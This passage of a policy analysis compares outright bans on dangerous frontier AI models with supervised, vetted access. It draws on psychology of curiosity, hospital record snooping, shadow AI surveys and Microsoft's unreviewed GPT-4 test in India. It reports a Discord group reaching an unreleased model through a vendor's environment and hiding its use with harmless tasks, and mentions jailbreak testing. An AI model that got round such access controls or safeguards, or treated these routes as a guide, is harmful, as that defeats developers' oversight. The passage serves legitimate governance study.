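| Main check on the holder | International inspections | Military inspections and civilian oversight | Largely the developer's own controls |

Commercial value may be the most important difference between a ban on AI access and earlier prohibitions. When the WHO asked laboratories to give up smallpox, few had much to lose. An AI company that bans its staff from using its best model gives up some of their productivity, and perhaps its lead over a competitor. Enforcement is harder too. Inspectors can find out that a warhead is missing by counting, but they can't detect copied weights that way because the originals are still there.

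Few organisations can train the most capable AI models, so a ban would need to cover few developers at first. Computers can also record who opens a model far more cheaply than guards can watch a warhead, but the records do not help once a copy has left the company.

High-reliability organisations also had outside pressure that AI laboratories largely lack. Bourrier stresses that society must demand failure-free work from them. The defining conditions that Roberts takes from Rochlin include that the organisation must stay reliable to be allowed to continue, and that others notice and criticise any decline almost at once. The public learns of a plane crash within minutes, but if an engineer quietly runs a forbidden model and nothing happens, outsiders may never find out, and the company may prefer that they don't.

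Roberts notes that all the organisations in the original project took many years to reach the standard the researchers saw. American air safety law dates from 1926, and carrier crews built on decades of earlier practice. An AI company, by contrast, may have to enforce a ban on a model that did not exist a few months before, with staff who have never worked under such a ban.

The smallpox ban is losing some of its advantages. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in the 1990s, and in 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had made horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA. Guarding the two official collections no longer ensures that nobody else will obtain smallpox.

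Conditions are most favourable for an AI ban when a company no longer needs the dangerous model. If a safer model does the same work, staff have little reason to open the old one, and the company can delete its copies without losing money. The newest and most capable model is the hardest to ban because everybody has a reason to use it.

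## The case for supervised access instead of a ban

People are most likely to break a ban on an AI model when they find the model useful. Supporters of supervised access for vetted people think a total ban leads others to use the model in secret, stops safety research and takes a tool away from the people who defend computer systems. Anthropic and OpenAI are the most prominent supporters, and both sell this kind of access.

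### People with a real need find another way

An employee who needs a forbidden tool to finish a job has a strong reason to get around the ban, as British Rail's shunters did when they stood between moving wagons. Butler (2026) argues in *Shadow AI in government* that outright bans lead people to hide their AI use further instead of ending it. Government agencies are slow to approve new software, while anyone can open a free chatbot immediately. In a survey by Thomson Reuters, which published Butler's article, 27% of government professionals admitted using AI tools their organisation had not approved.

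The survey does not show that bans fail, because unapproved tools are not always forbidden. Thomson Reuters also sells approved tools, so it has an interest in the conclusion. And a civil servant can open a consumer chatbot on a phone, whereas a laboratory's unreleased model runs only on machines the laboratory controls. An engineer barred from using that model is more likely to turn to a competitor's, and the laboratory then has no record of the work. Butler does not reject technical barriers, but thinks they work only if staff also get an approved tool that meets their needs.

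### Researchers need the model to repair it

Some faults appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. If it had banned all use from the start, it would probably not have found those faults, though it did need a temporary ban while it fixed them.

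Outside testers need access too. Before releasing its Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a general method of defeating a model's safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief test. OpenAI gave the same institute and its American counterpart a cybersecurity model to evaluate.

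This is a good argument against a ban with no exceptions, but it only justifies access for a few testers. A laboratory could give a named research team a waiver and forbid the model to everyone else.

### Defenders lose a tool

A model that can find security flaws for an attacker can also find them for the people who maintain the software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers have since fixed both flaws.

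The case for supervised access depends on how soon attackers will have a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have one within 6 to 12 months and might release it without safeguards against misuse. If so, banning Mythos Preview would have denied defenders their head start and protected them only briefly. The case is weaker for a model that nobody else is close to matching.

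A head start also helps only if defenders can use it. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company thought that checking and fixing them had become the bottleneck. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme seems to face the same bottleneck. *Daybreak*, the programme's page, reports 1,885 possible flaws across 65 open-source projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458. That is about one accepted patch for every four findings, though some findings may have been false alarms. In biology the delay could be much longer, since a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software patch.

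### Constant demand for exceptions

When a forbidden system has legitimate uses, its owner has to keep deciding who deserves an exception. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Some US government agencies also wanted it, even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred it from military contracts. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* quotes an official saying that every agency "except War" wanted to use the company's models.

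Supporters of supervised access would replace this lobbying with published criteria. An applicant could then see why it had failed, and an auditor could check whether the company had followed its own rules.

But criteria can loosen over time, as NASA's did for damaged O-rings. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April and announced about 150 more on 2 June. In the June announcement, it wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that it had not yet built them and, as far as it knew, neither had any other developer. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and described the model's new safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months and may have finished them, but it could also have lowered its standard, and outsiders would have trouble telling which had happened.

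### How Anthropic's programme works

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free usage. The partners were to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws and share what they learned.

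In June, Anthropic offered the next model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected partners. Both used the same underlying model but had different safeguards. Separate AI systems checked requests to Fable 5 and passed those about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. The switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic acknowledged that it would sometimes affect harmless requests.

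Anthropic kept the division when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* points to separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists who want the less restricted version. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for security work.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
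|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

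An individual applicant needs government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations seeking either of the higher levels must attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. On Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its user limit at those levels loses the special access everywhere until it is back within the limit. Anthropic can also withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

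These rules are clearer than most bans because a user can look up which kinds of work each level allows. Their weakness is that an organisation vouches for many of its own security measures, so a company with careless background checks could still attest that it does them.

### How OpenAI's programme works

OpenAI began a similar programme in February 2026. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) argues that a request to find flaws in some code could come from the code's owner or from an attacker, so restrictions meant to prevent harm also obstruct honest work. It therefore proposes checking who is asking. By April, OpenAI was opening the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) objects to any company trying to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promises objective criteria and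 more automated checks.

In August, OpenAI introduced two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes some safeguards from its general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced security requests, such as developing a working attack from several flaws. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them, or 2% with Blue access, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Vetting therefore greatly affects what a user can do, so a mistake in vetting could be serious.

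OpenAI controls access with identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations, and since September it has required individual users to have hardware security keys. It acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and misalignment. *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form, says the additional checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Both companies also profit from the access they control. Axios describes them as a new centre of power in cybersecurity because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. A commercial developer has an incentive to admit a large customer even if its security is poor, and neither company's published rules give an independent body the final decision on ordinary applications.

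### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

By November 2026, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use only, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates who spoke to Mills. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

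OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models.

Anthropic's practice supports that reply. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release an exploratory model, but that staff were using it heavily for coding, generating data and tasks that it carried out largely by itself. Yet Anthropic had become less confident in its risk assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also warns that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become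 more capable.

An internal-only policy keeps a model away from malicious customers, but it also denies the model to outside defenders. And it leaves the developer to supervise itself when its staff have the most to gain from using the model.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access. Howard thought this would stop the frontier from advancing, but a competitor could use the model to build a better one. His plan would also give attackers access to the model, and it relies on the laboratory obeying a ban on using its own most valuable tool for frontier work.

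### More partners, more ways to fail

The main objection to supervised access is that every partner adds people and computer systems that can fail. If each partner independently has a 1% chance of a serious lapse in a year, the chance of at least one lapse is 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, but the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview shows that the risk is real.

Supporters reply that a ban that everyone ignores leaves no record of who used the model or what they did with it. Under supervised access, the developer can look for misuse and cut off the account responsible. Partners also use the model without receiving its weights, so a lapse by one partner need not release a permanent copy.

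The records have gaps, though. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default and then deletes it in almost all cases, which may be too soon for an investigation that starts months later. Some customers have exemptions, and Anthropic keeps no such data for them. A ban can also produce records if the company logs every attempt to open the forbidden model.

The reply also compares supervised access with a ban that has already failed. In an invented example, a company admits 1,000 people, each with a 0.1% chance of attempting serious misuse, and monitoring stops 80% of attempts. The company should expect 0.2 cases of harm. If it instead bans everyone, but ten people secretly break the ban and each has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, it should expect 0.5 cases, so supervised access is safer. If only two people break the ban, the figure falls to 0.1 and the ban is safer,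 though the company must still weigh the lost benefits to defenders. The comparison therefore depends on how many people would break the ban.

The case for supervised access also depends on how bad one failure could be. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares today's frontier models to aircraft, which regulators test before use and can ground. He concedes that governments may need stricter measures if AI systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". With systems that dangerous, cutting off an account after the damage is done would help little.

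### Where the three views disagree

The three views on access prohibitions disagree on four points:

- **Whether curiosity defeats knowledge of danger.** People who expect bans to fail think somebody will look even after a clear warning. People who trust enforcement expect such cases to be rare. Supporters of supervised access worry more about people who need the system for their work, and a programme that checks professional need will not screen out curiosity.

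- **Whether institutions obey their own bans.** NASA kept granting itself waivers, while nearly all the laboratories holding smallpox gave it up. Supporters of supervised access expect pressure for exceptions and want rules for granting them in advance.

- **Whether teams restrain their members.** Aircraft carrier crews catch one another's mistakes, while colleagues at NASA helped one another accept damaged seals. Supervised access relies on teams too, since a developer cannot watch everyone in a partner's office.

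- **Whether safeguards can replace obedience.** If locks, logs and two-person rules work even when people want to break the rules, a ban needs much less goodwill from staff, and a developer can admit outsiders with less risk. If they fail under the same pressures as the people they are meant to control, both bans and supervised access still depend on people choosing to obey.

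## Whether curiosity overcomes a known danger

*The psychology of curiosity* (1994), by the economist George Loewenstein, describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that starts when people notice a gap in what they know. Loewenstein meant this information-gap theory to explain why curiosity can be intense but short-lived, why it goes with impulsive behaviour, and why the answer so often disappoints.

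A ban on a named AI model creates such a gap in knowledge, because staff have to know that the model exists in order to avoid it. If the company also says that the model is too dangerous to use, staff learn that it can do something remarkable but not what that is. An engineer who worked on earlier models may have a more specific question, such as whether this one can solve a problem that the last one couldn't.

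People do not try to fill every gap in their knowledge. *The demand for and avoidance of information*, which builds on Loewenstein's theory, argues that people seek answers to questions they like thinking about and avoid answers to questions they don't. An engineer who dreads finding out that the new model can do her job may be happy to leave it alone.

### Pens that might give a shock

In *The Pandora Effect*, Hsee and Ruan (2016) tested whether people will expose themselves to something unpleasant just to find out what it is. They named the effect after Pandora, who in Greek myth opened a box despite a warning and released the world's evils.

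In one study, 54 students thought they were waiting for an experiment to begin. The researchers told them they could pass the time by clicking ten pens, supposedly left over from earlier work. Some of the pens gave a 60-volt electric shock. Half the students saw red stickers on the five pens that would shock them and green stickers on the five that wouldn't. The other half saw yellow stickers on all ten and knew only that some pens had batteries. Students with yellow pens clicked about five of them on average, while students with red and green pens clicked about three, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*.

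Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* gives another possible explanation for this difference. A student who wants to try one live pen and one dead one needs two clicks if the pens are marked, but probably more if they aren't. So in a second study, Hsee and Ruan gave every student ten pens of each colour. Anyone who wanted one of each could click a red and a green and stop, but the students still preferred yellow. Two further studies used unpleasant sounds and pictures of insects.

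| Study | What people could do | Outcome known | Outcome uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pens, two groups | Click up to 10 pens | 30% clicked | 51% clicked |
| Pens, one group | Click up to 30 pens | 14% of red and green pens | 42% of yellow pens |
| Sounds | Click up to 48 buttons, for running water or nails on a chalkboard | About 28 buttons, when most had labels | About 39 buttons, when most had question marks |
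| Insects | Uncover pictures of cockroaches, centipedes and the like | Fewer pictures | More pictures |

In the study with sounds, students who clicked more buttons felt worse afterwards, so satisfying their curiosity did not make up for the noise. In the insect study, the researchers asked some people to predict how they would feel before they chose, and those people uncovered fewer pictures and ended up happier. If the same holds at work, a company could weaken curiosity by making staff think about the consequences before they open a restricted system.

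The students with marked pens clicked about two red pens each, knowing that both would hurt. If half the yellow pens were live too, the students in the other group took roughly two and a half shocks each. Uncertainty raised clicks by about two thirds but shocks by perhaps a quarter. Many of the shocks seem to have gone to students who knew which pens would hurt and who may have wanted to know how a shock felt.

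The main limitation of these studies as evidence about bans is that no student disobeyed anybody. The researchers had said clicking was allowed, and students could reasonably assume a university would not leave out a pen that did serious harm. The shock was momentary and hurt only the person who clicked. The students also had nothing else to do, unlike an engineer with a deadline.

Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* quotes Hsee asking whether people develop new weapons of mass destruction partly to satisfy curiosity, "without sufficient attention to potential risks". That is possible, but he and Ruan tested students and online volunteers. Scientists may be more curious than students, but they are also trained to handle hazards, so it is hard to guess whether they would be more or less likely to let curiosity override a known danger.

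### Known risks

The pen studies don't show how much danger people will accept to get an answer. *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (Lau, Ozono and colleagues, 2020) came closer to measuring this by showing people the odds. According to the British Psychological Society, hungry volunteers saw either a magic trick or a picture of food, then a lottery wheel showing their odds in a gamble. Winning raised their chances of learning how the trick worked, or eating the food, at the end of the session, while losing raised their chances of getting a mild electric shock.

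Volunteers often risked a shock to learn a secret of no practical use to them, even though they could refuse. Brain scans showed similar activity in the striatum, a region linked to reward, when volunteers gambled for answers and when they gambled for food. Headlines overstated what the scans add. *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* cautions that the same regions take part in many psychological processes, so activity there does not prove that people found something rewarding.

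The card-trick experiment is better evidence than the pen experiment that people will knowingly take a risk out of curiosity. But participants risked only a mild shock to themselves. Someone who accepts that risk to learn how a card trick works might refuse a much smaller chance of hurting strangers.

In *Uncertainty drives exploration of negative information across younger and older adults* (2023), Yagi, FitzGibbon and colleagues repeated the insect study in a modified form. They showed 35 Japanese students 100 covered pictures of animals, half unpleasant and half neutral. Some captions named the animal. Others gave only a hint, such as "Something like (but not) a mosquito", so that students knew roughly how nasty the picture would be but not what was in it. The students chose to see 47% of the unpleasant pictures when they had only a hint and 32% when they had the name. For neutral pictures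 the figures were nearly the same, at 89% and 87%.

The Pandora effect also appeared with the new method, but only when people expected something bad. When the caption named the animal, expecting something nasty cut viewing from 87% to 32%, and uncertainty raised it by only 15 percentage points, to 47%. On these figures, curiosity weakens the effect of a warning but doesn't cancel it.

Yagi and colleagues ran four studies with 407 people. Older adults reported less curiosity than younger ones in questionnaires, but uncertainty drew them to unpleasant pictures too. In the first study, students' scores on curiosity questionnaires did not predict how often they looked at unpleasant pictures after a hint. This result does not support using personality tests to screen out curious employees, though a sample of 35 could easily miss a real link.

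*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* describes experiments that fit the Pandora effect less well. People sat alone with their thoughts and a device for shocking themselves. When they could choose between several kinds of shock, they showed no clear preference for the one of unpredictable strength, though the Pandora effect would lead us to expect one. Most people tried every kind, and many told interviewers that they had been curious. In a second study, participants sampled each strength beforehand, and a smaller proportion shocked themselves. Loewenstein's theory would explain this, since they already knew how each shock felt. By the same logic, a company might reduce interest in a forbidden model by showing its staff recordings of what the model does.

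FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama review other experiments in which people paid money or risked shocks for useless information in *The seductive lure of curiosity*. The general finding looks fairly solid, although the same few researchers produced much of this work, and psychologists often leave failed replications unpublished. None of these experiments included a rule against looking.

### What an order not to look adds

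An explicit prohibition might strengthen curiosity. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when something threatens a freedom people believe they have, they feel an urge to restore it, which he called psychological reactance. Reactance makes the forbidden option more attractive, and it is stronger when the freedom is more important or the threat is more forceful.

Reactance and curiosity lead to different predictions about who will break a ban. Curiosity should be strongest about a model that staff have never used, while reactance should be strongest when a company takes away a model they were using last week, even though they already know what it can do. A new recruit who never expected access may be very curious but should feel hardly any reactance, because they have little freedom to lose.

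In 1996, Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested whether warning labels on violent television programmes put viewers off, like tainted fruit, or attract them, like forbidden fruit. Students who read programme descriptions were more interested in violent programmes that carried a warning, while labels that merely described the content did not have this effect. A company that announces that a model is too dangerous to release may similarly increase interest in it. But saying that you would like to watch a programme is very different from breaking a rule at work, and students may take a warning about television violence as a promise of excitement rather than a description of a hazard.

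The classic experiments with a real prohibition tested children. In 1963 the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith forbade children to play with an attractive toy, under either a mild or a severe threat. Two years later Jonathan Freedman tested how long the effect of such an order lasts. He showed boys aged roughly seven to ten a set of toys, including a battery-powered robot that was the best of them, and told them not to play with the robot. He told some boys only that it would be wrong, and others that he would be very angry and would have to do something about it. He then left many of the boys alone with the toys for a few minutes, and nearly all obeyed, whichever threat they had heard.

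About six weeks later, a different adult brought the boys back for what seemed to be an unrelated test and let them play with anything in the room. Most of those who had heard the severe threat and been alone with the robot now played with it, compared with about a third of those who had heard the mild one. Freedman argued that a boy who obeys a mild threat has no strong outside reason for his restraint, so he comes to believe that he does not want the toy or that playing with it is wrong. A boy who obeys a severe threat can attribute his restraint to fear, which disappears when the adult leaves. Freedman had also stayed in the room with some of the boys during the first session. The severity of the threat made little difference to whether these boys played with the robot later, as his explanation would predict, because his presence had given them all an outside reason to behave.

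In the experiment, the severe threat worked as well as the mild one while it was in force, and the boys who later played with the robot had permission. The result therefore does not show that heavy penalties backfire, although it is sometimes read that way. It does suggest that people who obey only out of fear may stop once enforcement lapses. A ban on an AI model could last for years, through changes of management and gaps in monitoring, so it may matter whether staff believe in the reason for it. However, the robot was not dangerous, and engineers may not respond as nine-year-olds do.

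### Hospital staff and patient records

Many hospital employees can open electronic patient records but are allowed to open only those they need for their jobs. Some look at others anyway, even though the computer logs who opened what. About a quarter of breaches of patient data involve employees looking at records without authorisation (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022, *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*).

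Their trial took place at a large American academic medical centre between January and July 2018. The centre's monitoring system caught 444 medical staff opening the records of patients they were not treating. The researchers picked 219 at random and emailed them that same night to say that the system had identified them, that they had no known work-related reason to open the record, and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. The other 225 got no email. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

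| | Warned by email | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |
| Further violations involving the same patient | 4 | 313 |

The unwarned staff mostly went back to the same person's record, which suggests they were interested in somebody they knew. The centre's rules forbid staff to look up relatives, friends and colleagues without written authorisation. The researchers did not report motives, so some staff may have been worried about a sick parent rather than curious.

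Of the 326 further violations, 88 came within ten days of the first, but 56 came more than 90 days after it. A patient's record changes as treatment continues, so even if curiosity is as short-lived as Loewenstein believed, each new test result gives an acquaintance something else to wonder about. Similarly, with every new task, people would wonder how well a forbidden AI model would do it.

A single email almost entirely stopped this behaviour among the people who received it. The email reminded them of the rule and also revealed that somebody was watching, and the trial cannot separate the two effects. Learning that they were being watched seems likely to have mattered more, because medical staff would generally already know that patient records are private.

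The paper's title page calls the trial nonrandomised, although the text describes random selection. The methods section also mentions a statistical test on hospitals' Medicaid costs, which is unrelated to this trial and presumably left over from another paper. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for detecting this kind of snooping. The gap between 2% and 40% is too large to be explained by a muddled sentence about statistics, but the trial covered only one medical centre and would have missed anyone who responded to the email by asking a colleague to look instead.

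The study also doesn't show how many employees snoop, because it included only people who had already broken the rule at least once and the paper does not give the total number of staff. The danger was to the patient's privacy. Employees risked a reprimand or losing their job, but nothing in the record could hurt them.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme of supervised access to the model. The report, published two weeks after the launch, relied on one anonymous source, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

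The users belonged to a Discord chat channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. At least one of them evaluated Anthropic's models as a contractor and had permission to use some of its systems for this. They reached Mythos Preview through the environment of one of Anthropic's vendors.

The unauthorized users of Mythos Preview seem to have acted out of curiosity. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reprints extracts in which the source describes a group interested in playing with new models, "not wreaking havoc with them". They gave Mythos Preview no cybersecurity tasks and had it build simple websites, partly so that Anthropic would not notice them. They also claimed access to several other unreleased Anthropic models.

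Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) describes the access as lasting "for weeks". The published dates support at least two weeks. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026) reports that the group could still use the model when Bloomberg's story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems or extended beyond the vendor's environment. It does not seem to have published its findings.

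The users tried to avoid notice, which makes honest ignorance hard to believe, so this was almost certainly a violation. It also fits Reason's category of optimising violations, which serve a personal goal unrelated to the job. It is much less clear whether curiosity overcame a known danger. The users stayed away from the one kind of task that made the model dangerous, so they may have thought their own use was harmless. They may also have doubted the warning, which could deter them only if they believed it. They had some reason for doubt, because the warning came from the company selling the model. That same week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's promotion of the model as "fear-based marketing".

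Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) argues that either the model was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed, in which case the lapse was a colossal mistake, or Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The first seems closer to the truth, even though nobody is known to have been harmed, because a model that is very dangerous in a criminal's hands can be harmless when a hobbyist uses it to build websites. Anthropic had not chosen these users and was fortunate that their aims were so modest.

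David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access. The group's hobby matters as much as the number of people with access, because people who spend their free time looking for unreleased models are far more likely than the average employee to try to use one. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model. This is more plausible given that outsiders were able to get in, but the group's access is not evidence that anyone else got in.

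### An experiment with a real ban

| Evidence | Real ban? | Serious danger? | Professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pens, sounds, insects and magic tricks | No | No | No |
| Freedman's robot | Yes, at first | No | No |
| Patient records | Yes | To patients' privacy | Yes |
| Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes, mainly to other people | At least one |

A convincing test would combine all three conditions and count the people who obeyed as well as those who did not. Researchers could not ethically give volunteers a dangerous model. But a company that already blocks access to such a model could record every attempt by its staff to reach it, without letting anyone in. It would need to interview the people involved to separate deliberate attempts from accidental ones.

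The company could also randomly assign teams different messages. One team might get only the order, another the order with recordings of the model's behavior in testing, and a third the order with a threat of dismissal. The recordings should reduce attempts if the information gap drives violations, and the threat should increase them if reactance does, especially among people who had used the model before. Freedman's result suggests checking again months later, after managers have stopped mentioning the ban. Staff would probably know that the company logs their activity, so the experiment would measure obedience under monitoring, as the hospital's emails did.

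A record without attempts would have to cover many people or many years to show that attempts are rare. Suppose a company bans *n* people from a model for a year and nobody tries to open it. If each person's yearly chance of trying is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 3/*n*. With 500 employees, a year without attempts is therefore compatible with a *p* of 0.6%, and at that rate the chance of at least one attempt in the following year would be about 95%. To be reasonably confident that *p* is below 0.1%, the company would need a year without attempts from about 3,000 employees, or six years from 500.

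## Whether institutions break their own bans under pressure

Curiosity tempts people to open a system they don't need. Institutional pressure arises when deadlines, competition, orders from superiors or operational need make a rule easier to break than to keep. The evidence ranges from office workers who use chatbots against company policy to the US military's attempt to stop using Claude during a war.

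### Office workers and forbidden AI tools

Shadow AI is employees' use of AI tools that their employer has forbidden or not approved. In April 2026, Wakefield Research surveyed 1,250 office professionals about it for PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations. The respondents worked outside IT, in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US, at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Janke (2026), in *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*, reports that 66% had used AI tools at work although they believed company policy did not allow it.

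Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes a similar survey by Cybernews, a technology news site, and HR Dive describes one by Anagram, a security training company. The table compares both surveys with the Thomson Reuters survey that Butler cites.

| Sponsor | People asked | What they admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PagerDuty, 2026 | 1,250 office professionals in four countries | Using AI at work that they believed policy did not permit | 66% |
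| Anagram, 2025 | 500 full-time US employees | Using banned AI tools at work | 45% |
| Cybernews, 2025 | More than 1,000 US employees | Using AI tools that their company had not formally approved | 59% |
| Thomson Reuters, 2026 | Professionals across industries | Using AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned | 34% overall, 27% in government |

Companies often have no rule about the unapproved AI tools their employees use. In the Cybernews survey, only 10% of employees said their company strictly prohibited such tools. Even if all of them used the tools anyway, about five in six of the employees using unapproved tools were not breaking a strict ban. Of all employees surveyed, 23% said their company had no official policy, 16% didn't know whether it had one, and another 16% said it actively encouraged unapproved tools.

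PagerDuty's figure for the use of forbidden tools is nearly double the Thomson Reuters figure for the use of unapproved tools. Every forbidden tool is also unapproved, so forbidden use cannot be more common than unapproved use within the same group of workers. Either the surveys reached very different workers or people understood the questions differently.

Another PagerDuty result suggests that some people answered loosely. Among those who had used AI outside company policy, 48% reported formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. If 66% of all respondents had broken policy, employers would have formally punished about a third of all respondents over AI, which is hard to believe. Janke also describes the 66% in two ways, once as a share of all office professionals and once as a share of those who have used AI.

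Asking whether people have ever broken a rule also gives a higher figure than asking whether they break it now. In Anagram's survey, 45% of employees had used banned tools at some time, and 38% of those, or about 17% of all the employees, had done so within the past month.

The sponsors have an interest in high figures. Anagram sells training against risky behaviour, and Janke recommends moving staff to "proven platforms", which is what PagerDuty sells. The Cybernews press release quotes an executive at nexos.ai, a company that sells businesses a controlled way to use AI. But a university-led survey also found a high figure. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in 2024 and 2025. Nearly half of the employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy. This category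 is broader than using a forbidden tool, because it includes pasting confidential data into a permitted one.

Managers often know that their workers use unapproved AI tools. In the Cybernews survey, 57% of shadow AI users said that their direct manager knew of their use and supported it, although the wording doesn't make clear whether this covers all users or only those who had shared sensitive data. Among executives and senior managers, 93% used unapproved tools themselves. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% thought that their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders. A worker whose boss approves of a forbidden tool is breaking the company's rule but not defying anyone she deals with day to day, so it makes more sense to say that the company is ignoring its own ban.

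Pressure from managers can also create a need for a forbidden tool. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an American official who refuses to see any work that staff have not run through AI. Another official complained about GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, and said that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. Neither described breaking a rule. But if the first official's staff had only the tools the second complained about, some would probably commit what Reason calls a situational violation.

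These percentages are poor estimates of how many people would open a hazardous AI system. An employee who pastes a letter into a chatbot may see no danger in it, and most people would presumably be more careful with a model that could help someone make a weapon. The reasons people break the rule may be more similar in the two cases than the rates are. Only 33% of the employees Cybernews asked about approved tools said the tools fully met their needs, and an engineer cut off from the company's best model would have the same complaint.

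### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, the board was to review the most capable models before their first release. Neither company was supposed to release one of these models to the public until the board had cleared it.

Late in 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 quietly on people in India through its search engine, Bing, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. The claim comes from an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation.

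Microsoft's account of the episode changed over time. When the company launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, it did not at first reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India, Semafor noted. Outsiders discovered the test through old complaints. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes a public test in November 2022, in which users met the kind of erratic behaviour that later embarrassed Microsoft after the launch. Later in 2023, Microsoft told the British government that the joint review process had covered GPT-4. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that the Indian test had gone ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but after the article appeared, it acknowledged that some of the Indian results had come from an early version of GPT-4, which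 the board had not reviewed beforehand.

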